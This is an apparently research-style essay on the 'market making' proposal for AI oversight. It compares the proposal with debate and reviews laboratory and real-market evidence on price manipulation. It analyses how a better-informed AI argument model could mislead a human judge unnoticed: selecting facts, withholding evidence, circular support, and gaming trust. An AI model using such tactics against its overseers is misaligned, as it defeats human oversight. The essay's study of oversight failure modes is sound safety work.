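Hanson probably has the best answer for a verdict market. After an insider has placed all the bets she can, she gains by revealing her evidence and persuading others, because she can then sell at the new price. Michael Abramowicz, a legal scholar, goes further in his own chapter of *Information Markets*, proposing to pay traders to sway other participants. He expects some to release false information when they think they can get away with it, and relies on other participants' incentive to expose it. Both ideas require someone who can check the evidence.

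All these replies treat the insider and the manipulator as different people. A single trader can be both, and then the case for accuracy breaks down. In the simplified model, if the manipulator is also the only trader who knows the contract's value, v, her best order satisfies:

m − m̄ = [(v − v₀) + 2λw(T − T̄)] / [2λ(1 + λw)]

The market maker can't separate the insider's news from her bias because her order combines them into one number. Good news with a low target can produce the same order as no news with an average target. The price now resolves a fraction 1/(2(1 + λw)) of the variance, which is always less than the half that an honest insider would reveal. With the same preferences and ordinary noise as before, λ is about 0.025 and the typical error rises from 7.1 cents to 7.7, whereas the same bias in an uninformed outsider reduced it to 5.0. Nobody else has the information needed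 to profit from the insider's bias, and she has no reason to correct it.

*How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) notes that in Kyle's original model, the price moves towards whatever the insider believes, even if she is wrong. But discounting everything she does also causes harm. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation chose worse policies even when there wasn't any.

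### A verdict market with one trader model

A verdict market meets the condition that others know about the manipulation, because M, which acts as the market maker, is trained on many arguments from Adv. If Adv consistently pushes predictions too high, M can learn to lower them by the same amount, unless H ends up sharing the bias.

Money is not an obstacle in training, but Adv's reward is never negative. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator, by contrast, loses money by distorting prices, and her losses fund the people who correct them. Rewarding Adv through a market scoring rule would restore the penalty for distortion, though a large enough outside incentive could still outweigh it.

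The scheme has no other traders, so a noisier Adv doesn't reward anyone for researching the question independently. A later copy of Adv can earn something by rebutting an earlier one, but it has the same knowledge and may have the same bias. Hanson argues that a market with influence over policy can't stay thin, because speculators will arrive to bet against whichever side spends the most, but this scheme has only one trader model, so no speculators can arrive. Hahn and Tetlock warn in their introduction that prices may not be useful when only one or two people hold the information.

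The condition that the manipulator be uninformed doesn't hold here, because developers want Adv's arguments for the things Adv may know that H doesn't. If M treated those arguments as noise, it would lose the information the scheme is meant to obtain.

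## The case that one better-informed AI trader cannot be checked

A verdict market has neither rival traders to correct Adv nor an outside event, like the vote count in an election market, that eventually shows who was right. It settles on what H believes, and Adv may know more than both M and H. If Adv leads H to a false conclusion, M learns to predict that conclusion, and nothing later in training exposes the mistake.

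Sceptics conclude that M can be no more reliable than H's judgement of whatever Adv chooses to show. They worry that Adv might select facts to mislead H or write something that stops H from reading further. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also argued in the comments on *AI safety via market making* that the scheme could fail even if Adv never made a false statement. He doubted that a verdict market could handle questions as hard as debate can, and that training would settle on the right answer. Hubinger replied to both objections.

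### How hard a question H can settle

In a verdict market, H has to reach the right answer from the arguments in the transcript, with no reason to trust whoever wrote them. Shah thought a debate judge has an easier task, because the judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better.

He compared the two schemes using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is very hard to find. For example, filling in a large sudoku grid may take a long time, but checking a finished one is easy. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, researchers believe, much more.

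A typical PSPACE problem is whether White can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves. If Black has ten options on each of 20 turns, a full proof has to cover 10²⁰ lines of play. In a debate, one AI plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. Each player wants to win, and if both play perfectly, the result shows whether White can force a win. A single Adv could write out the same game, but H couldn't tell whether Black's moves were the best available.

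Shah's example is adding up a list of numbers when each argument may combine only two. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 adds up to 31. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the total is 33, with 9 from the first half and 24 from the second. Her opponent disputes the 24, so she splits it into 14 and 10. He disputes the 10, and the judge can see that 2 and 6 make 8. Each doubling of the list adds only one split, so a debate over 1,024 numbers takes ten. In a verdict market, H has no reason to believe Adv's claim about half the list, so Adv would have to show all 1,023 additions.

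In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step Bob chose and three more to check it.

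This works because Bob wins by exposing an error, so if he doesn't point one out, there is probably none to find. A later copy of Adv could take Bob's role in a verdict market, but it earns nothing for exposing an error that M has already discounted.

### Letting Adv cite M's own answers

Hubinger replied that a verdict market can add up the list even faster than debate if Adv may cite M's answers to smaller questions. He edited his proposal so that Adv can query M about anything, not just the question at hand. H then accepts only two kinds of argument:

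- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

Suppose training has continued until no argument that H accepts can change M's predictions. Hubinger proves by induction that M must then give the right total for a list of any length. For a list of one number, the only argument H accepts gives that number. If M predicted anything else, Adv could earn a reward by making that argument, so M must be right. Now suppose M is right about every list shorter than n. For a list of length n, the two halves are shorter, so M's answers for them are correct, and H can check the final addition. The only argument H accepts therefore gives the correct total, and M must already predict it.

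In the example above, if M answered 33, Adv could correct it by pointing out that M's own answers are 9 for the first half and 22 for the second, which H would add to get 31. A fully trained M would answer 31 before Adv wrote anything.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger applies the same idea to long calculations. H checks one step and relies on M for the state of the calculation just before it. Nobody could read through 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but H can refer to any one of them by a number about 100 binary digits long. Market making can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which contains all of PSPACE. A follow-up named after a different proposal, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gives an updated ranking:

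| Scheme | Problems it can solve, at least |
|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Market making | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP, which contains EXP |
| Market making with pointers | R, every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly |

Pointers are short labels that stand for texts too long for H to read.

These results reverse Shah's ranking of market making and simple debate. He accepted that market making could solve any computable problem if H trusted M's answers and training worked. But the proofs assume that the models reach the lowest possible loss and that H follows a strategy designed for the problem. Hubinger notes that an answer can be correct at that loss even if H can't verify it. Debate is also limited to problems in NP if we count only answers that a judge can verify.

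Real models make mistakes, and these accumulate over a long chain of trusted answers. If M gets one addition in a thousand wrong, and the errors are independent, a total built from 1,023 additions is free of errors only 36% of the time. H sees only the last addition and would accept the wrong total. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the whole procedure on the smaller questions too, so that M is trained on them directly. That should reduce the errors, but his guarantee still holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

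### Circular support

Shah's main objection to this reply was that H would be trusting answers H can't check, and that wrong answers might support each other. Suppose M predicts that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Adv can defend each answer by citing the other. Shah asks the reader to imagine much longer equations, where H can check the rearrangement but not the arithmetic. H would then accept both wrong answers, and M would have a low loss on them.

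The summing strategy avoids this because every claim depends on claims about shorter lists, down to a single number that H can look up. Hubinger believed that H could in theory insist on this structure for any computable claim. Shah answered that H couldn't do so in practice, and compared the idea to saying that H could in theory write a perfect reward.

Another commenter thought training might deal with the problem by itself. If M predicts that all but the last number in a list add up to 143, and the last number is 12, H can simply add 12 to get 155. H should find this more convincing than a roundabout argument by subtraction, especially if H knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on easier questions. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones.

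The commenter conceded that this is less natural outside arithmetic, and Shah said that was his main point. If the question is whether a company should enter a new market, it isn't obvious which supporting questions are simpler. A claim about customers may depend on a claim about competitors, which depends on the customers.

Shah was unsure how much the problem would matter, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer, and M would have to be wrong in a consistent way along all of them to maintain a false answer. He also thought debate was only partly protected from the problem. A debate shows a whole chain of support, so an opponent can point out a short circular argument, but one longer than the debate might go unnoticed.

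### Whether the price settles

Hubinger's strategy also requires H to ignore every other kind of argument. Suppose Adv says it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and therefore estimates the total at 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. If this claim shifts H's estimate even slightly, Adv has a reason to make it. Hubinger replied that Adv will stop benefiting from the trick if another argument would undo its effect. Shah answered that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit into the transcript.

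He illustrated the difficulty with a row of coins. M and Adv can see them all, but H can look at only one at a time. H is asked how many show heads, and answers with the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins. Each coin that Adv reveals then moves H's answer by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads and the run allows ten arguments. H's initial estimate is 500. If Adv reveals coins at random, H will typically see six heads and four tails, and will answer 6 + 990/2 = 501. M has access to the true answer, 600, but it minimizes its loss by predicting about 501. Adv earns something for every coin because M can't predict which coin will come next. M's prediction moves by about 0.4 for a head and 0.6 for a tail, so Adv earns almost 0.5 per argument on average without pushing M towards 600.

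If the run were long enough to reveal every coin, M could give the true answer at the start, but then Adv would earn nothing. Shah expected Adv to avoid this by sometimes saying nothing useful, which would keep M uncertain. Hubinger's definition of myopia rules out this random withholding.

However, Adv can have a reason to withhold information even if it treats M's current prediction as fixed. Suppose the only coin shows heads and Adv has one argument left. H will answer 1 if Adv reveals the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't. If M predicts 1, Adv earns 0.5 by staying silent and nothing by revealing the coin. If M predicts 0.5, the reverse is true. Adv earns the same either way only when M predicts 0.75, and that prediction is right on average only if Adv reveals the coin half the time.

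With more arguments left, the same reasoning applies at each step, and the chance that the coin stays hidden halves every time:

| Arguments left | M's prediction | Chance that H never sees the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.984 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.1% |

So longer runs largely solve the problem when one piece of evidence settles the question, but they don't help if every argument has a persuasive counterargument. Suppose H ends at 0.9 if the last argument is in favour and at 0.1 if it is against. Whatever M predicts, Adv earns most by finishing with the argument that takes H further from that prediction, so no definite verdict is stable, however long the run. The best M can do is predict 0.5, the average of the two verdicts, while H's verdict is random. Shah suspected that the only equilibrium in such cases is a random mixture of strategies, which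 gives the true answer only some of the time.

Shah also thought debate had firmer theory behind it. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and he believed one could prove that training AI players against each other would reach the game's equilibrium. Adv's training doesn't fit a standard problem of this kind, because Adv is rewarded only for its current argument, even though that argument changes the situation it faces next. He guessed that M would not converge to the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data and model capacity.

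Some questions may also take H far longer to settle than any question in training. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still haven't settled centuries later. If every training run stops after a fixed number of arguments, M will learn to predict H's opinion at that point, which may depend mostly on H's background and temperament. Hubinger intended runs to stop when M's predictions converge, but he said he couldn't predict what M would do if they converged more slowly on a new question than on any in training.

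### What a better judge would fix

Several of these failures depend on how H judges. If H used Hubinger's halving strategy on the coins, M's answers for the first 500 and the last 500 would add up to 600, and M would learn to predict 600. Shah agreed that such a strategy exists, but he didn't think it was reasonable to expect H to find one for every question. Circular support is also avoidable wherever H can tell which questions are simpler.

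H could even remove the incentive to hide the single coin by adopting M's latest prediction unless Adv showed it to be wrong. Silence would then never move M, and Adv could earn a reward only by correcting an error. But H's verdict would no longer test M independently, because H would adopt any error that Adv missed or chose not to mention.

A better strategy can't give H access to facts that only Adv has observed. In the summing and coin examples, H can look at any number or coin and lacks only the time to look at them all. Hubinger's proofs likewise break a problem into steps that H can check, so they cover an Adv that is better than H at computing but not one with private evidence. If Adv alone heard what a supplier promised in a phone call, no series of smaller questions leads to something H can verify. In a human market, another person on the call could trade against a false report.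 Debate adds a rival, but the rival may not have heard the call either, or may choose not to speak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes debaters who withhold their best answer among the open problems for debate, along with systematic errors by human judges.

A better judge would not guarantee that training finds the right equilibrium either, and the early implementations provide little evidence on this. In 2024, Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that openly available language models can play M and Adv, but it had not yet implemented the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* stops a run after ten judgements from M, or earlier if the last three predictions lie within 0.2 of each other. An M that moved from 0.45 to 0.60 and back would therefore count as settled, even though it had changed its answer twice. The experiments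 also used the same model for both M and Adv and assumed that both acted in good faith, so they did not test a trader that knew more than M.

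## Do other traders undo a false price? Laboratory experiments

Since the early trials of market making did not test a better-informed trader, the closest evidence comes from laboratory markets with human subjects. The experimenters know what each asset is worth, so they can pay some traders to distort the price and measure whether the others correct it. In some of these experiments the manipulators did no detectable damage, but in one they left the price with no information.

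### Traders who allowed for the bias

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an early test in 2006. Their subjects traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out the true value. The experimenters then offered some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. These manipulators bid more, but the other traders changed the prices they were willing to accept, and the market stayed as accurate as before.

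Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that the bias was in a known direction, which made it easy to allow for. Hanson and Oprea's theory similarly assumes that other traders know the manipulator's average target. Damage from manipulation would also have been fairly hard to see in this market, because its prices did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, according to *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*.

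In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), eight traders bought and sold tickets that were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three. Five forecasters, who had no clues, watched the trading and guessed the ticket's value, earning 250 units of experimental money if they were right. In half of the sessions, four of the eight traders were manipulators. They shared a target of 0 or 100, and the closer the average forecast came to it, the larger their bonus, up to 200 units. The target matched the true value in half the rounds, so it gave no information about what the ticket was worth.

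The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when their target was 100 but had no effect on it when their target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasters became less accurate.

However, these manipulators had only a modest reason to try. If one of the five forecasters switched to the target, the average forecast moved by 20 points and each manipulator gained 40 units. A manipulator who bought a single ticket for 60 lost more than that if it turned out to be worthless. All four manipulators also received the bonus no matter who traded, so each was better off leaving the expensive trades to the other three, which a lone manipulator can't do.

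### Forecasters who saw only past prices

The forecasters in that experiment watched every bid, offer and sale as it happened. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, tested how much this helped. They showed new forecasters the price histories from the same markets, but not the running sequence of bids and offers.

The table gives their estimates of how often a forecaster chose the value that the eight clues together supported. Some of the percentages are calculated from the coefficients they report.

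| How the eight clues split | No manipulators, live trading | No manipulators, price history | Manipulators, live trading | Manipulators, price history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 63% | 60% | 59% | 51% |
| 6 to 2 | 74% | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| 7 to 1 | 83% | 76% | 76% | 54% |
| 8 to 0 | 89% | 83% | 82% | 55% |

The figures in the last column are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Even when all eight clues agreed, forecasters who saw only the prices from a manipulated market did no better than a coin flip.

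The table also shows a smaller drop for forecasters who watched live. Tila and Porter found that drop statistically significant, so the original conclusion that manipulators did no harm was probably a little too optimistic.

They suggest that bids and offers helped because the manipulators were most active there. Bids were significantly higher when the target was 100, and offers to sell were significantly lower when it was 0. A forecaster watching live could see someone pushing the price, which was not visible from the completed trades alone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

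Tila and Porter also asked groups of three to forecast from the price histories. Without manipulators, the groups did worse than individuals, choosing correctly 69% of the time when all the clues agreed, compared with 83% for individuals. With manipulators, neither groups nor individuals did better than chance. Replacing a single judge with a small panel would therefore not obviously help.

### A manipulator who knew the answer

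Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders again had clues that were right two times out of three, and the market ran for 20 rounds. Four experienced traders took turns as the manipulator, with one of them active in 16 of the rounds. The manipulator differed from those in earlier experiments in several ways:

- She knew the true value of the asset, while everyone else had at most a clue.
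- She had 1,200 units of cash, compared with 300 for each ordinary trader, which gave her a third of the money in the market.
- She kept none of her trading profits and paid none of her losses.
- Her pay depended entirely on how much the forecasters bet on the wrong outcome. She earned $6.25 for a round if they put half their money on it, and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active but not in which rounds.

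In a session without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the price justified by all the clues together. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Deck and colleagues also ran a session in which the ordinary traders shared the same larger sum of cash, and the correlation there was 0.59, so extra cash alone doesn't explain the drop.

The forecasters did no better than the price. Bets by those with earlier experience of the market had no detectable relationship with the true value. Beginners tended to bet on the wrong outcome, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the true value.

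In the last four rounds with a manipulator, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. If manipulators had always pushed the price away from the truth, anyone could have found the answer by betting against them. People who had been forecasters before tended to bet against price movements, but it didn't help them.

The manipulators also made money from trading in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, even though they had no reason to care about trading profits. On average, each ordinary trader lost 9% of her starting cash in those rounds. This is the opposite of what happens in Hanson and Oprea's theory, where a manipulator's losses reward other people for correcting the price.

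The balance between bids and offers still reflected what the other traders believed, because the manipulators made only 22% of the bids and offers, even though they took part in 57% of the trades. The five forecasters who earned the most followed that balance and ignored prices, while the five who earned the least followed prices. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator would learn to exploit people who trust the bids. That seems likely, since the manipulators in the earlier experiment had already relied mainly on bids and offers.

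This is the most worrying result in the laboratory literature, but each version of the market was tested in only one session, so the price collapse was seen in just one group of eight ordinary traders. The manipulator also had knowledge, money and a strong motive, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them caused the collapse.

### Purchases that might have come from an insider

In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (2009), Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz studied a simpler kind of manipulator, a computer program with no information about the asset. Twelve people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and three of them knew which. The program bought ten shares early in each round and sold them later.

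When the true value was low, prices were significantly higher with the program in the market. Some uninformed traders took its purchases as a sign of good news and bought too, which pushed the price up further. The three insiders knew the value was low, but the rules didn't let anyone sell shares they didn't own, which limited how far the insiders could push the price back down.

*Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) reports a larger experiment, with 432 subjects, that varied what the insiders knew. The asset could be worth 125, 375 or 525. In one version, four of the twelve traders knew its exact value. In the others, six or all twelve traders knew one value that it did not have. The program raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and some traders knew its exact value. When nobody knew the exact value, the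 program's purchases had no significant effect, apparently because the other traders had less reason to infer anything from them.

The effect was temporary. The program never significantly changed the last price of a round, so anyone who used the closing price avoided the distortion. The program still earned more than the average trader, which again suggests that manipulators don't reliably lose money.

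The subjects knew that an uninformed program was in the market, but they didn't know how it traded. They were misled because they couldn't tell its purchases from an insider's. A verdict market makes this problem worse in one respect, because every argument comes from a trader that people expect to be well informed.

### Accurate prices that managers ignored

A manipulator can cause harm by making the price wrong or by making people distrust a correct price. Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan designed the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* to distinguish these two harms.

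Each of their 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers and ran for 14 rounds, for a total of 196 markets. In each round one of three possible states was true, and each state had a security that paid out only if that state was true. Half the traders could rule out one of the two false states, and the other half could rule out the other. The managers saw the prices of completed trades but no bids or offers. They then voted for one of three policies or the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, either of the other policies lost her 400, and the status quo earned her 100.

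In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who each earned 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy that the manipulators knew was wrong. In half the sessions, everyone knew at the start of each round whether there were manipulators. In the other half, everyone except the manipulators knew only that there was a 50% chance that the round had them.

| Manipulators present? | Did everyone know? | True state had the highest price | Managers chose the right policy | Managers chose the manipulators' policy |
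|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 93% | 2% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | 21% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 43% | 20% |

(In rounds without manipulators, the last column shows the policy that the same two traders knew to be wrong, although they had no reason to want it.)

The second row shows the effect of lost trust. The highest price identified the true state 95% of the time, but the managers chose the right policy in only 76% of markets because they couldn't rule out manipulation. A manager who always voted for the policy with the highest price would have earned 374 units on average, while the managers' actual votes were worth 237. When they knew there were no manipulators, their votes were worth 312 out of a possible 343.

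The fall in correct policies from 93% to 76% is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065), but the increase in votes for the status quo from 2% to 13% is significant.

When manipulators were present, both harms occurred together. Prices indicated the true state less often, mainly because the manipulators drove up the price of a false security until it was hard to tell from the true one. Announcing the manipulators' presence seems to have helped honest traders resist them, but only slightly.

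The managers then made things worse. They could still have gained by following the highest price, but their votes earned them less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. When they knew manipulators were present, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy other than the one with the highest price. They also missed a useful clue in the size of the price gap. When manipulators were known to be active, the highest price was right in 14 of the 15 markets where it was at least four times the next highest.

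In five of the 14 sessions, following the price in rounds with manipulators would have earned less than keeping the status quo, so simply telling managers to trust the market would not have solved this. They needed a way to tell which prices to trust, and they had only limited success at finding one.

People may also trust the less reliable source. The same article describes an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu that compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets did better, but both the participants and outside observers said they trusted the groups more. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for a verdict market, because the human reads arguments, as in a discussion, before reaching a conclusion.

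### How closely these markets resemble a verdict market

The two experiments in which manipulators did little or no harm are the least like a verdict market. In both, several manipulators shared the work, they paid for their own trading losses, and nobody in the market knew the answer. Veiga and Vorsatz's program acted alone but had no information to hide. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's manipulators knew only that one state was false, and they faced six other traders who together had enough information to identify the true one. The managers in Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's experiment are still a good model for the people who would use M, since they had to decide how far to rely on a forecast that someone might have distorted.

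Deck and colleagues came closest to this situation. Their experiment included one trader who knew the answer, didn't care about trading losses and gained from other people's mistakes. That trader had a much stronger motive to mislead than Adv would get from its training reward, which is the same for moves towards the truth and away from it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to an Adv that has gained an outside incentive.

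Even this manipulator shared the market with eight other traders, each with an independent clue. The forecasters who did well in her market relied on the other traders' bids and offers, and Tila and Porter's forecasters also did better when they could see bids and offers. M and H have no other traders to learn from, because everything they read after the question comes from Adv.

All these experiments also used auctions in which people traded with one another, rather than a market scoring rule. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan suggest that a logarithmic market scoring rule might limit manipulation by restricting how far prices can move, but they did not test this.

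A verdict market has some advantages over the laboratory markets. Adv has to offer arguments, and H can check parts of them, which nobody can do with a purchase. M would also see far more than the 20 rounds that Deck and colleagues' forecasters saw, so it might learn Adv's habits much better than they learned the manipulators'. But those forecasters found out the true value after every round, whereas M finds out only what H concluded.

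## Do other traders undo a false price? Real markets

Traders in real markets can read the news and study opinion polls, so they might notice a false price more easily than laboratory subjects do. But real markets are harder to study, because nobody knows what a contract on a future event is worth. To deal with this, researchers can push prices up or down at random. If other traders fully undo the pushes, contracts pushed up should soon have the same average price as those pushed down.

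Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi did this on a large scale for *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. From December 2023 to April 2024 they traded on Manifold, a website where users write questions and bet on the answers in a currency called Mana. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. In the first group they bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They made only one trade in each market they traded in, then tracked the price gap between the first two groups.

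| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders moved prices part of the way back, but more than half the gap remained after 60 days. The 60-day figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. It also includes 46 markets that had already paid out, where an old trade could no longer affect the price. In the 771 markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

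### Why the pushes lasted

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the result with a model in which each trader estimates the event's probability and bets against any price that differs from that estimate. If someone pushes the price from 50% to 55%, a trader who believes 50% will bet on "no", which lowers the price. But traders in the model dislike risk and have limited money, so they stop betting before the price returns to 50%.

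They may also treat the price as evidence. In the model, a trader's revised belief is

λ × price + (1 − λ) × original opinion

where λ is the weight she gives to the price. If her original opinion was 50% and λ is 0.4, a price of 55% moves her to 52%. She still thinks the price is too high, but she has less reason to bet against it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose original opinions were spread evenly between 0 and 100%:

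| Weight on the price (λ) | Share of the push that traders eventually undo |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 1 | 0% |

When λ is 1, everyone believes whatever the price is, so nobody sees a reason to correct it. Adding traders helps because together they have more money to bet. Sixty-one traders who ignore the price undo 82% of the push.

The model implies that a false price should fade faster in busy markets and in markets where traders can find an estimate elsewhere. To test the second idea, Rasooly and Rozzi checked which questions also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that Manifold users often discuss. The table shows the gap after one week.

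| Feature of the market | Gap in markets with the feature | Gap in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Above-median number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Above-median number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

All four differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Metaculus result is the most relevant to AI oversight, because a Metaculus forecast gives traders an estimate that the push did not directly affect. Traders undid 47% of the push in markets with a Metaculus counterpart and 23% in the rest. However, only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart, and those questions may also have attracted better-informed traders. The experiment randomised the pushes but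 not the features of the markets, so it can't show that the outside forecast caused the faster correction.

### Small pushes in quiet markets

Traders had little to gain from correcting these prices. The preregistered plan for Rasooly and Rozzi's *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (2023) excluded every market that would cost 200 Mana or more, then worth $2, to move by 5 points. Even at that limit, Manifold's pricing formula implies that a trader who knew the true probability was 50% could expect to earn only about 10 cents by moving the price from 55% back to 50%.

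Users had other reasons to trade well. They could turn Mana into donations to charity, and Manifold ranked them by earnings. Some ran automated programs that searched for mispriced contracts. But few people were trading in most of these markets. Of the 556 markets that the experimenters pushed, 104 had any trading in the day before the push, according to the registered plan for a follow-up to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Some of the false prices may have lasted because nobody looked at them.

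Lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, though. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, traders undid only 37% of the push in a week.

In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether real money would make a difference. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in Sweepcash, a second currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days, a correction of 42%. That looks faster than in the main experiment, but the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the correction was 43% for Sweepcash and 51% for Mana. Activity therefore seems to explain the difference better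 than money does, although the Sweepcash sample is too small to be sure.

The experiment could also understate what a determined manipulator can achieve. Rasooly and Rozzi traded once per market and always by the same amount, while a manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of the bets. They also suggest that someone might move a price by posting comments, which they did not try. Posting comments would be closer to what Adv does, since Adv moves M's prediction with text.

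### Earlier studies found faster corrections

Before the Manifold experiment, most researchers believed that traders undo manipulation quickly. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at horse-racing tracks and cancelled them before the race. He compared each horse with a similar one he had not bet on. His bets visibly changed the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Some bettors seem to have taken the bets as a sign of inside knowledge and others did not, and the effects of the two groups roughly offset each other.

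This is weaker evidence of correction than it appears, because Camerer removed the distortion himself when he cancelled a bet. He tested whether a false signal would attract other people's money, not whether they would have corrected a bet he left in place.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes an experiment in which the bets stayed in place. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of the researchers made 11 rounds of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, using a digit of the Dow Jones stock index to decide which party to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all the money traded there, and raised the return on the contracts he backed by about 4% in the first half hour. Half of this effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

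Iowa ran two markets on the election. One paid out on which candidate won the most votes, and the other on each candidate's share of the vote, so news about the campaign should move prices in both. When Rhode and Strumpf pushed the price in only one market, the other barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the trades for news. When they pushed prices in both at once, the effect lasted about a day. They point out that a real insider would want to trade in both markets, so traders had more reason to think these trades were informed. Traders also had no unmanipulated price for comparison. The estimates for the combined pushes are imprecise, but they fit the Manifold finding that an outside forecast makes prices harder to distort.

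Rhode and Strumpf also examined a suspected attack on TradeSports, an online exchange, during the 2004 campaign. On 15 October a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within another three minutes, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a smaller drop of 13 points in September.

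Traders can easily question a sudden 44-point fall, because only dramatic news could justify it and they can check whether there has been any. A 5-point change in a quiet market needs no special explanation. Rasooly and Rozzi think their pushes may have lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible.

The older evidence is more mixed than Rhode and Strumpf's overall conclusion suggests. They collected newspaper reports about election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials openly bet on their own candidates. The reports contained 19 accusations that someone was betting to distort the odds. In presidential races, the odds returned to their earlier range within days. When they included races for governor and mayor, the odds were still unusually high five days after accusations of manipulation in favour of Democrats. These were only accusations, so real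 news could have caused some of the changes.

*Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) reports evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. It argues that manipulation can, under certain conditions, weaken the case for using such markets instead of opinion polls. Rasooly and Rozzi note that it is hard to tell whether manipulation succeeded in historical cases like this one, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

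The Manifold experiment does not overturn all of this earlier work. Its large random sample could detect lasting effects that 11 rounds of trades might miss, but its markets were much less active and covered more obscure subjects. Anyone betting on a presidential election can read dozens of polls, while the market price may be the only probability estimate for a Manifold question about a YouTube personality.

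### A trader who held a price in place

A wealthy trader can prevent a correction even when others can see that a price is wrong. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, the largest exchange for that election. One anonymous trader accounted for a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the campaign, and lost almost $7 million.

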